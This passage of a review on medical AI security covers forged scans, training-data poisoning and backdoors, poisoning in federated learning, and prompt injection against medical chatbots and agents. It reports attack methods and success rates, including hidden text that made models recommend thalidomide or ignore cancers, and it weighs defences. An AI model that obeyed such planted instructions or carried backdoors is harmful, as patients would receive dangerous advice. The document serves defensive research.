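All the defences above assume that the attacker starts with a true image and changes it a little, so they don't address scans whose content is false. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues published CT-GAN, which uses a generative model to add signs of disease to a CT scan or remove them. If someone adds a convincing tumour to a lung scan, even a perfectly robust model will report a tumour, because the image shows one. Certification doesn't help, because the change is far larger than any certified radius. Bortsova and colleagues left forgery out of their study because they considered realistic fakes hard to make and control. That was a fair judgement in 2021, but image generators have improved a great deal since.

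Fraud that uses another patient's picture, like the mole fraud described earlier, is easier to catch. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues note that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and search for the same image under other names.

Levy and colleagues think tampering after capture, whether forgery or invisible noise, should be handled outside the model. Hospital image networks are fairly closed, so encrypting traffic and keeping systems up to date would shut out many attackers before they reached an image. They also recommend digital signatures, in which the scanner encrypts the fingerprint taken at capture with a secret key that only it holds. Any workstation or AI program can then use a matching public key to check that neither the pixels nor the patient details have changed. This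 is safer than a stored fingerprint alone, because an intruder who alters the image can't produce a valid new signature. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. The check is useful only if programs run it before they read the image.

A signature is probably a better investment for the emergency department's triage model than any of the model-level defences, since the likely attacker is an intruder in the archive and the hospital owns the scanner. It does much less for the insurer who receives a photograph of a mole. Like a fingerprint, it would still be valid for a picture taken through a lens with a computed sticker on it. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues suggest having a third party process the raw images, so that neither the payer nor the provider can adjust them. That would not prevent the sticker attack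 either, because the processing begins only after the camera has taken the picture.

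## How can training data and model updates be protected from tampering?

A digital signature on a chest scan protects that one image, but the triage model also depends on the thousands of labelled scans it was trained on. If someone has tampered with those, the model can give a wrong answer about a genuine scan.

Poisoning can do two kinds of damage, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Flipped labels, such as scans with clots marked as clear, make a model worse overall, which a developer may notice in testing. A backdoor doesn't change accuracy on clean inputs, so ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to contain the trigger, which can be a faint pattern in an image, a phrase or a style of writing.

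### How poisoned data gets in

Language models learn mostly from web text, and anyone can publish on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 percent of one typical training collection.

Hospitals supply the medical images used for training, and the most likely attacker there is an insider. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a longer analysis by the group behind *Veneno digital*, point out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add to training collections as part of their jobs. People who label images, or who rate a chatbot's draft answers so that the developer can improve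 it, could also corrupt the training data, and some of them are outside contractors. An intruder who takes over a labelling computer, as the AI agents did with MONAI Label, could do the same.

Abtahi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which fake patients visit clinics with scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software records as genuine. They know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario, but it shows that a false record can come from a legitimate source.

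A developer who builds on somebody else's model inherits any tampering already done to it. In 2024, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1 percent of its weights (its adjustable numbers), and the model did as well as before on other tasks (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*). Building a model in-house doesn't avoid the problem, because a hospital usually starts from an outside model too and has a smaller security team than a large supplier.

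The last route for tampering is federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A single dishonest hospital can send harmful changes to the shared model.

### The New York University experiment

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known medical test of poisoned web text in Nature Medicine in 2025. They used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5 percent of its documents.

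The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and replaced genuine text with them, starting with 0.5 or 1 percent of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

The researchers then lowered the share of false text. In the smallest test, false claims about vaccines replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001 percent. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at this share, but that figure is a total, so it isn't comparable with the 4.8 percent rise.

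The rise is modest, but the attack's low price is more worrying. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, explains that an attacker would only have to put false articles online in time for web crawlers' scheduled visits. But the experiment altered a copy of the Pile directly, and a real attacker's articles would also have to get through any filtering a developer applies.

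The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so the scores didn't reveal the damage. Benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA test knowledge across medicine by counting how many questions with known answers a model gets right. They don't measure false claims in the text a model writes in response to open questions. The researchers also tried to repair the models after training with more careful prompts and instruction tuning (further training on examples of good answers), but the harm remained.

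One remedy is to check a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, for example that a certain drug treats a certain disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and flags the passage if the graph doesn't support the relationship it asserts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a test. Its F1 score, which combines the share caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7 percent. These figures imply that about 80 percent of the flags were correct, although the paper gives 81.3 percent, which doesn't quite fit the other two. So for every 100 harmful passages, the program would catch 92, miss 8 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. If harmful passages are rarer in ordinary use than in the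 test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

The check works with any model, runs on ordinary computers and takes almost no time. Its main limit is that it relies only on what is in the graph. It may flag a new treatment as false, and it can't detect that an answer has left out a warning or that a true statement is wrong for a particular patient. Somebody also has to protect the graph from tampering.

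### How few samples are enough?

Abtahi and colleagues give the same figure as *Veneno digital*, 100 to 500 poisoned samples, and estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years. They acknowledge that some of their claims rest on measurements and others on judgement.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 samples are enough, usually with at least 60 percent success | Laboratory studies, mostly on non-medical benchmarks |
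| Detection takes 6 to 12 months or more | The researchers' estimate |
| Eight attack scenarios, from missed pneumonia to biased organ allocation | Hypothetical; medium confidence in five, low in three |
| Disagreement between models can expose poisoning | A proposal that nobody has tested in hospitals |

The table supporting the first claim in their analysis lists a clinical use for each row, such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but several of the experiments used everyday photographs or general language tasks. These experiments show that the method works on the same kinds of network, but they are weaker evidence about any particular medical product.

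Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents in the training data that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

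Other experiments suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted a subtle preference in ordinary-looking training text, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The cost estimate for LLaMA 2 also assumes that the share matters. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a rare trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so no amount of clean text contradicts it, whereas false claims about vaccines compete with many true ones. If so, a larger dataset gives little protection against backdoors but some against general misinformation. Many medical image collections are too small to give much protection against either. In a set of 10,000 images, 250 poisoned ones are already 2.5 percent.

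### Records of origin, and screening

Data provenance is a record of where each item in a dataset came from and who has changed it. A contributor can sign a dataset or model file cryptographically, so the developer can check that nobody has altered it since. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) includes this among the main defences against poisoning. Provenance also helps after an attack, because a developer who learns that one contributor was dishonest can find everything that contributor supplied, remove it and retrain.

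A signature shows who supplied the data but not whether the data is accurate. An insider can sign mislabelled scans, and a supplier can sign a model without knowing somebody poisoned it. Abtahi and colleagues compare this to the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed malicious code because it arrived in the company's own updates.

Developers can screen the content of a dataset before training by removing items that look unusual or fail a manual check, and a second reader can relabel a random sample of scans to look for flipped labels. This should catch careless attackers, but careful ones make poisoned items resemble the rest. None of the 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably stopped their attack, even when the filtering model was given information about how the attack worked. Their main tests used entirely poisoned datasets, which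 is an extreme case. They recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of the finished model, though their own audits detected the attack only some of the time and did worse when the model had a backdoor.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and earlier studies disagree on this.

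### Limiting any one hospital's influence

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each hospital. The hospital trains it on its own records and sends back an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's numbers. The server combines the updates into a new model, usually by taking an average weighted by how many records each hospital has, and starts another round.

Suppose that five hospitals each propose a change to one of these numbers. Four are honest and propose changes of 3, 4, 6 and 7 thousandths. The table shows how the result depends on the fifth hospital's proposal when all five have equal weight. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest.

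| The fifth hospital proposes | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −80 (malicious) | −12 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 80 (malicious) | 20 | 6 | 5.7 |

The malicious hospital can push the mean as far as it likes, but the median stays between 4 and 6 whatever the hospital sends. The server calculates the median separately for every number in the model, often many millions of them. Another rule, Krum, picks the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the others.

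The median works only if most of the hospitals are honest, and it works best if they resemble one another. If four honest hospitals proposed 1, 2, 8 and 9, a dishonest fifth could put the median anywhere from 2 to 8. Even when nobody is attacking, a hospital with unusual patients can look like an outlier, and its proposal then tends to have little effect on the median.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained a model across four centres to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT images, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. They then added random noise to one centre's data. With heavy noise, averaging the centres' updates made the shared model useless, while taking their median brought it close to normal in most cases, though some configurations still suffered badly. With light noise,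 the median's advantage was less consistent, since slightly corrupted data can look like ordinary differences between centres. A skilled attacker would avoid crude random noise and aim for small changes, which this defence handled less reliably.

Backdoors are a more precise form of tampering. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated medical image models, found that when the server simply averaged participants' updates, triggers planted by compromised participants worked in up to 99.93 percent of cases on one set of microscope images and 100 percent on another.

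A rule can limit the damage from an attack without identifying the hospital that caused it. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, 30 percent of participants were malicious and sent updates ten times too large. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, including maliciously.) Several robust rules kept accuracy at about 64 percent, but the best F1 score for identifying the malicious participants was about 51 percent, and one of the rules doesn't identify them at all. A consortium that relied on these rules might contain an attack and still accuse the wrong hospital.

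### How privacy protection hides poisoning

A hospital's model update can leak information about its patients. In a test where the attacker already had the original scans and tried to identify which ones a centre had trained on, Raggio and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Secure aggregation, which masks each update so that the server sees only the total, lowered the AUCs to between 0.23 and 0.56 without making the images worse.

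But a server that sees only the total can't find the median or notice an odd update, so standard secure aggregation hides poisoned updates while protecting patients' privacy. A partial solution might be for hospitals to vote only on the direction of each change, since the server can count votes from a total. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes a rule of this kind, which also makes the size of a malicious update irrelevant.

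Privacy law also makes poisoning harder to detect once a model is in use. Suppose a poisoned triage model misses clots in one small group of patients, and each of 20 hospitals sees two such cases a year. Each hospital would probably attribute its two cases to chance, but comparing all 40 might reveal a pattern. That comparison requires linking identifiable records across institutions, which the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU data-protection law GDPR both restrict.

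Abtahi and colleagues explain that both laws allow some processing for health-care operations or security, but a hospital has to establish a legal basis, write formal protocols and avoid discriminating against the patients it singles out. Most institutions avoid large-scale searches of this kind because they fear breaking the rules. Investigators may also need evidence of an attack to justify the analysis that would produce that evidence.

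Hospitals could get around this by sharing counts instead of records. Each hospital could report how often its model was wrong for each broad group of patients. Small groups would still be a problem, because a count of two can identify people. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data across the 27 EU countries, could look for models that behave differently from one country to another. They also warn that the system would give attackers 27 national bodies to target, some with weaker security than others.

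### Comparing independent models

A hospital can look for poisoning without anyone else's records by running several models on the same cases. Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which combines models from different suppliers with earlier versions of the same model. It first records how often the models normally disagree. Expert panels of radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 percent of cases, so a single disagreement means little. Staff would instead look for changes from the normal pattern, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. If one supplier's model disagrees with all the others, that model is suspect. If all the current models agree with each other but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

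Nobody has tested this method against real poisoning in a hospital. Its computing costs, the number of alerts and the share of false alarms are unknown. The extra models would also add to the cost.

Models with different architectures may still share a weakness. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, but they also report that a few hundred poisoned images can compromise both convolutional networks and vision transformers. If two suppliers train on the same poisoned public dataset, their models may well give the same wrong answer. Before paying for a second model, a hospital should find out what data that model was trained on, which again requires records of the data's origin.

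A different approach is to choose models whose intermediate steps a person or a simple program can check. Dynasmile, which analyses video of a patient's smile for orthodontists, reduces the video to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. If a poisoned version produced an anatomically impossible measurement, a basic rule could reject it, but a subtler version could pass by shifting every measurement slightly within the normal range. The approach also suits tasks with measurable parts better than tasks such as spotting a faint nodule.

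### Checks before each update

Suppliers of language models release new versions every few weeks, and each one could introduce poisoned data. Artsi and colleagues describe how some hospitals now check new versions. The hospitals first run automatic tests, including tests for bias and unsafe doses. Then they run the new version in the background on real cases and log its answers without displaying them, so that staff can later compare them with the current version's answers. Finally, they release it to a few users, with software that restores the old version if results get worse.

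These steps should catch most accidental faults and cruder kinds of poisoning. They are less likely to catch a backdoor, because the trigger may never appear during the trial. The poisoned models in the New York experiment would also have passed any test built from the usual benchmarks. Better tests would include open-ended questions on the subjects where a false answer does most harm, such as vaccines and drug doses, and would have a knowledge graph or a doctor check the answers.

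Restoring an earlier version of the model works only if that version is clean. If detection takes 6 to 12 months, a hospital that updates every few weeks could have replaced its model ten times by then. It would need to keep old versions, and records of what went into them, for at least a year.

For hospital chatbots that search documents or act on their own, malicious instructions in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. An attacker who uses such instructions doesn't have to wait for the next round of training.

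## How can medical chatbots and AI agents withstand malicious instructions?

Medical chatbots and agents read a lot of text written by outsiders. When a doctor asks a hospital assistant to summarise a referral letter, the software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request, the letter, and perhaps guidelines or older notes fetched by a search tool. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to favour the system prompt, but this is only a learned tendency, and the right wording can override it. Databases once had a similar flaw, which let text from a search box run as a command, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models still have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Hauke, Clusmann and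 colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say*.

In medicine, planted text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. A specialist's note that recommends a drug is supposed to influence whoever reads it next, and a false note citing an expert consensus looks just like a true one. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a February 2026 release from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, describes a study of nine leading models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A filter that removed everything resembling advice would also remove much of the useful information in a patient's record.

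*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 paper on health systems, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might try to make an assistant list every patient with HIV. In an indirect injection, the malicious instructions are in something the model fetches or receives, and the user may never see them.

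With a chatbot, a person has to believe the wrong answer and act on it, but an agent that can write notes, order tests or prescribe may act on it directly. If the agent files a false note, that note becomes input for the next model and the next doctor. Software that renews prescriptions is already close to acting directly in this way. One example is the Utah pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot has been tested by security researchers.

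### Tests on commercial models

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) reports the Korean experiment that drew unsafe advice from commercial models. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, from a diabetic interested in red ginseng to a pregnant woman with nausea, and had a simulated patient and a model exchange six turns in each. At the third turn, software added hidden text to the patient's message. In some scenarios this text tailored an unsafe suggestion to the patient's situation, and in others it supplied invented studies and guidelines. The researchers then checked whether the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. They tested three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and ran each scenario three times with the hidden text and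 three times without.

The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues with the attack (94.4 percent) and in 4 of 108 without it. Only Claude 3 Haiku ever resisted, in 6 of its 36 attacked dialogues. These included all three in which the attacker wanted it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In 69 percent of the attacked dialogues, the unsafe recommendation persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

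For the scenarios with extremely high potential harm, the paper reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues, or 91.7 percent. However, its table lists five such scenarios with nine attacked dialogues each, or 45 in total, so the paper seems to have swapped this figure with the one for the next category down. If so, the correct figure is 42 of 45, or 93.3 percent, which is not substantially different.

In October 2025 the researchers ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each company's flagship model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that using a larger model was not enough to prevent the attack.

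All these tests gave the attacker a strong position. The hidden text was inside the patient's own message, as if malicious code in the browser had rewritten it, and a model is supposed to act on what its user writes. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, measured how much the placement of the instructions matters. Across 13 older open models, instructions in the user's question led to severely harmful answers in 64 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 64 percent when the instructions were in a retrieved document. Planted documents still led to answers of at least moderate harm in 53 to 92 percent of cases. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the researchers used a model to judge the answers and counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge's output was unreadable, which happened in about 27 percent of judgements.

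Attackers can also put instructions in pictures. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images of 18 confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, to run 594 attacks on four models. The attacks told the model to ignore the cancer, either in the prompt or in text written into an image, which was sometimes so faint or small that a person would probably overlook it. The attacker only has to write text, without computing the pixel changes used to fool image classifiers. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer, in percent.

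| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, so no hospital should have relied on them. Faint text was also much less effective against the two Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it. A model that can read fainter text might be easier to attack this way.

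Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, considered an attacker who controls the system prompt, such as a dishonest company that offers a custom chatbot built on someone else's model. On 200 patient notes, malicious prompts cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 88 to 6 percent. They raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1 to 61 percent and of an MRI scan from 30 to 94 percent. Fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples had similar effects, and the poisoned model's MedQA scores stayed within about three points of a cleanly tuned model's. The simplest remedy Yang and colleagues propose is to let users see the prompts.

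### Newer models and teams of models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of their models in these studies. There appears to be no published medical test of prompt injection on the strongest commercial models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say how much the old rates have fallen. Newer models aren't always safer. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 was easier to manipulate than the earlier Llama 2 models, and that GPT-4o was no harder to manipulate than GPT-4.

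The newest medical results, from October and November 2026, come from open models. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added a passage to the end of each of 591 exam-style patient cases, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model orders, and six tried to persuade it. Qwen3.8 switched to the attacker's answer in 29 percent of the cases it had answered correctly, and Llama 3.3 did so in 52 percent.

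The researchers also tested teams, in which several copies of a model discuss a case the way specialists would, with mixed results. One team design brought Qwen's rate down to 22 percent, while another pushed Llama's up to 61 percent. Every member of a team reads the same record, so the same planted text misleads all of them. In the Llama team, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five clean cases and almost two thirds of the attacked ones.

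### Defences that depend on the model

A developer can train the model to ignore instructions in documents, warn it in the prompt, or have other software screen what it reads. Sakib and colleagues compared these methods. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer switched to the attacker's, for a single model and for a team with the design that did worst with Llama.

| Defence | Qwen, single | Qwen, team | Llama, single | Llama, team |
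|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 26.8 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1 | 18.7 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Detector that rejects suspect records | 18.3 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 36.3 |
| Filter that removes suspect text | 14.3 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| Model trained to resist injection | not tested | not tested | 48.9 | 54.7 |
| Separate check against the patient's findings | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

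Training helped little here, and it cut the Llama team's accuracy on clean cases from 81 to 62 percent. The model was trained to ignore orders, but most of the passages only contained a false opinion. Training may still help when companies do it thoroughly. Clusmann and colleagues suspect that thorough training explains why only Claude 3.5, of the four models they tested, benefited from extra instructions to behave ethically. Those instructions cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 65 to 28 percent.

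Warnings are the cheapest defence, but the best-known evidence for them comes from a study of errors rather than attacks. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai gave six language models fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82.7 percent of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). Adding a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent. Mount Sinai's release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, quotes a researcher as saying the line cut such errors "nearly in half". However, the researchers did not design the made-up details to get past a warning, as an attacker would.

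A larger Mount Sinai study from September 2026 came closer to simulating an attack by giving 20 open models unsafe clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders cut harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, the answers fell into more than one category about a fifth of the time, so one safe answer in a buyer's test is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

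Warnings have been unreliable against text designed to mislead. In the table, a warning helped Qwen and did nothing for Llama. Lee, Jang and Choi also found uneven results. A stricter system prompt reduced cases of severe harm from planted documents from five to one on the largest Qwen 2.5 model, but slightly increased them on some Llama-based models. It also made Meditron, a medical model, refuse twice as many harmless questions. A warning is worth including because it costs almost nothing, but a hospital should test it on its own model.

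The filter in the table looks for planted instructions and removes them. It was the best of the existing defences on the exam cases, but it flagged none of the texts in two other medical benchmarks because those texts use persuasion instead of instructions. A model can also reword the input first, which may disrupt a carefully written attack. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate of malicious prompts by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but only 6 on Llama 3.3.

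The last row of the table shows Sakib and colleagues' own method. They found that when a passage had fooled a model, the same model rejected it 84 to 89 percent of the time if asked to judge it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results. Their system therefore first sorts each sentence of the record into findings (what somebody measured, saw or heard from the patient) and judgements (diagnoses, advice and instructions). If any judgement supports the answer the system has just given, a second step tests every judgement against the findings alone. The system deletes those that fail and answers again. The extra steps cost about $2 per 1,000 records, and accuracy on clean cases changed by less than one point.

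The method has three weaknesses. It sometimes deletes true advice that the checking model lacks the information to confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37 to 83 percent without the defence, but only to 52 percent with it. The method also doesn't check the findings, so a false blood result would pass through. Attackers who could see the answer and rewrite their text up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 54 to 84 percent without the defence.

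Even at the lower success rates, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each planted letter has an independent 4 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 letters works is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent.

Hauke and colleagues tried to detect malicious instructions from a model's internal activity. They planted text in 50 hospital discharge letters telling the model to leave illnesses out of its summary, then used a second model to translate the first model's internal activity into words. A judging model caught 2 of the 50 manipulations when it saw only the summaries and 49 when it read the translated activity instead. The method did much worse on the stealthiest attack, which made the model recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in all 50 cases. The judge caught 7 of those from the internal activity and none from the answers. A hospital that rents a commercial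 model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so only the supplier could run this kind of monitor.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The other approach assumes that some attacks will get through and restricts what a fooled model can do. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, argues for putting safety controls in the software that coordinates an agent's steps instead of relying on the model to recognise planted text. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that agents need limited permissions, auditable records, and a way to pass a case to a person.

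Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises letters needs to read one patient's file and save a draft, but not to search other files or send email. Separation splits the work between a part that reads untrusted text but cannot act, and a part that acts but never receives that text. The reading part can pass on only a form with set fields, so a command hidden in the text cannot reach the part that acts.

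A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces on the model's output, such as a maximum dose or a fixed list of drugs the assistant may order. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a bedside system with limits of this kind. Before anything goes into the record, one program rejects any text with a number it can't trace to the patient's data, and another rejects answers that don't have the expected three-sentence form. The designers wanted to catch the model's mistakes, but such checks work the same way on an attack. The designers concede that tracing numbers doesn't stop the model from misinterpreting them.

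These designs follow from how software permissions work, but there is little medical evidence on how well hospitals implement them. An attacker can't get past them by trying repeatedly, as they might with a filter. If the assistant has no way to send email, no number of malicious letters can make it send one. But a hard limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. A dose limit based on body weight fails if the software takes the weight from the attacker's letter.

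### A referral letter with a planted instruction

Suppose a clinic refers a 70-year-old woman with knee pain to a hospital whose AI assistant reads letters, writes summaries and drafts orders. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when combined with high-dose ibuprofen. The referral letter mentions a small shadow on her lung that needs another scan in three months. Someone with access to the clinic's computers has planted instructions in the letter for the assistant to draft an order for high-dose ibuprofen, send her record to an outside address, and leave the lung shadow out of the summary. A real attacker would probably want only one of these, but each has to get past different defences.

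| Layer | Stops the ibuprofen order? | Stops the record leaving? | Stops the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, warnings and filters | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Separation | No, it can arrive as a treatment request | Yes | No |
| Least privilege | No, drafting orders is the assistant's job | Yes | No |
| Hard limit on drug interactions | Yes, with the hospital's own drug list | No | No |
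| Doctor's approval | Perhaps | Only if sending needs approval | Only if the doctor reads the letter |

The theft of the record is the easiest to prevent, because the form has no field for sending it elsewhere and the assistant has no permission to do so. The ibuprofen order gets further, because the part that reads the letter can enter ibuprofen on the form as the clinic's request, and the part that drafts orders has no rule against drafting it. An ordinary program then compares the draft with the pharmacy's list of the woman's medicines, finds warfarin and blocks the order. If the program used the list of medicines on the form instead, the attacker could have had warfarin removed from it.

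Nothing outside the model reliably stops the omission, because a summary with a sentence missing breaks no rule. It might help to have software search the original letter for words such as "nodule", "shadow" or "repeat scan" and alert the doctor if the summary doesn't mention them. This would work because the planted passage only adds to the letter, so the clinic's own sentence about the lung is still there. An attacker who could also delete that sentence would deceive a human reader just as well.

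### What a doctor's approval catches

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check highly critical decisions, and most hospitals would name a doctor's signature as their main protection. There is little evidence on how well such human review works against attacks. Lee, Jun and colleagues list the absence of clinicians as a limitation of their experiment, and no published study appears to have measured how often busy clinicians approve an order that an attacker planted.

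The closest evidence on whether doctors would notice an attack comes from a check that Hauke and colleagues made on their own results. A second-year resident and a board-certified specialist read 234 of the model's answers and marked those that looked manipulated. They flagged almost none of the summaries from which the attack had removed illnesses, because they had only the answers and couldn't compare them with the original letters. When the attack had added a drug recommendation through text in an image, they flagged 87 or 74 percent, depending on how the researchers had planted the text. The two doctors were also looking for manipulation. A doctor approving drafts at the end of a clinic would not be, and would have reason to trust the next summary after hundreds of good ones. Hauke and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians tend to accept a model's recommendations because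 they are usually accurate and read plausibly.

If the doctor has to read the letter, the assistant saves little of the time the hospital bought it to save. It is better for the assistant to ask for the doctor's approval only when an action is hard to reverse or an instruction came from outside the hospital. The software can show the relevant passage of the letter beside each line of the summary, so that the doctor can check it in seconds. This wouldn't reveal an omission, so the word search has to run on the letter itself.

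The screen where a doctor approves an order should also take the drug, dose and known interactions directly from the order and the pharmacy system, and label the model's explanation as the model's. If the model writes the description of the order, an attacker who has manipulated it controls both the order and the reasons given for it. Yang and colleagues saw manipulated models produce plausible justifications for bad advice, including reasons why a particular patient shouldn't have a vaccine.

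Hospitals could measure how often their reviewers miss errors in drafts. With the staff's agreement, a safety team could add a few wrong drafts to the approval queue, count how many the doctors sign, and intercept them all before they reach a patient. If doctors signed half of them, the hospital would know to put a hard limit on the riskiest orders.

A chatbot that talks directly to patients has no such reviewer. Lee, Jun and colleagues warn that patients, unlike health professionals, may mistake an invented study for genuine medical guidance.

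## How should cost and place of use decide which defences to adopt?

Every defence has drawbacks, and some of them affect patients whom nobody would have attacked. A triage model trained to resist altered images may miss a clot that the ordinary version would have found, and a filter that protects a hospital's AI assistant may delete a specialist's genuine advice. Before adopting a defence, a hospital needs to know how it affects care when there is no attack, as well as how many attacks it stops.

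### What defences cost

The best-measured drawback of defence is lower accuracy on unattacked images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network on five collections of small medical images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by between 2 and 12 percentage points, for example from 88.6 to 76.1 percent on tissue slides and from 82.9 to 72.6 percent on eye scans. The adversarially trained models classified 57 to 74 percent of attacked images correctly, while the ordinary ones got almost all of them wrong.

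The loss of performance on clean images seems smaller in image synthesis, where a model turns one kind of scan into another. *RobMedNAS* scores such models from 0 to 1 by how well the tissues in the generated scan overlap with the true ones. Adversarial training lowered the score by nearly 0.01 on clean images but raised it under attack by about 0.2 for bone and 0.06 for soft tissue.

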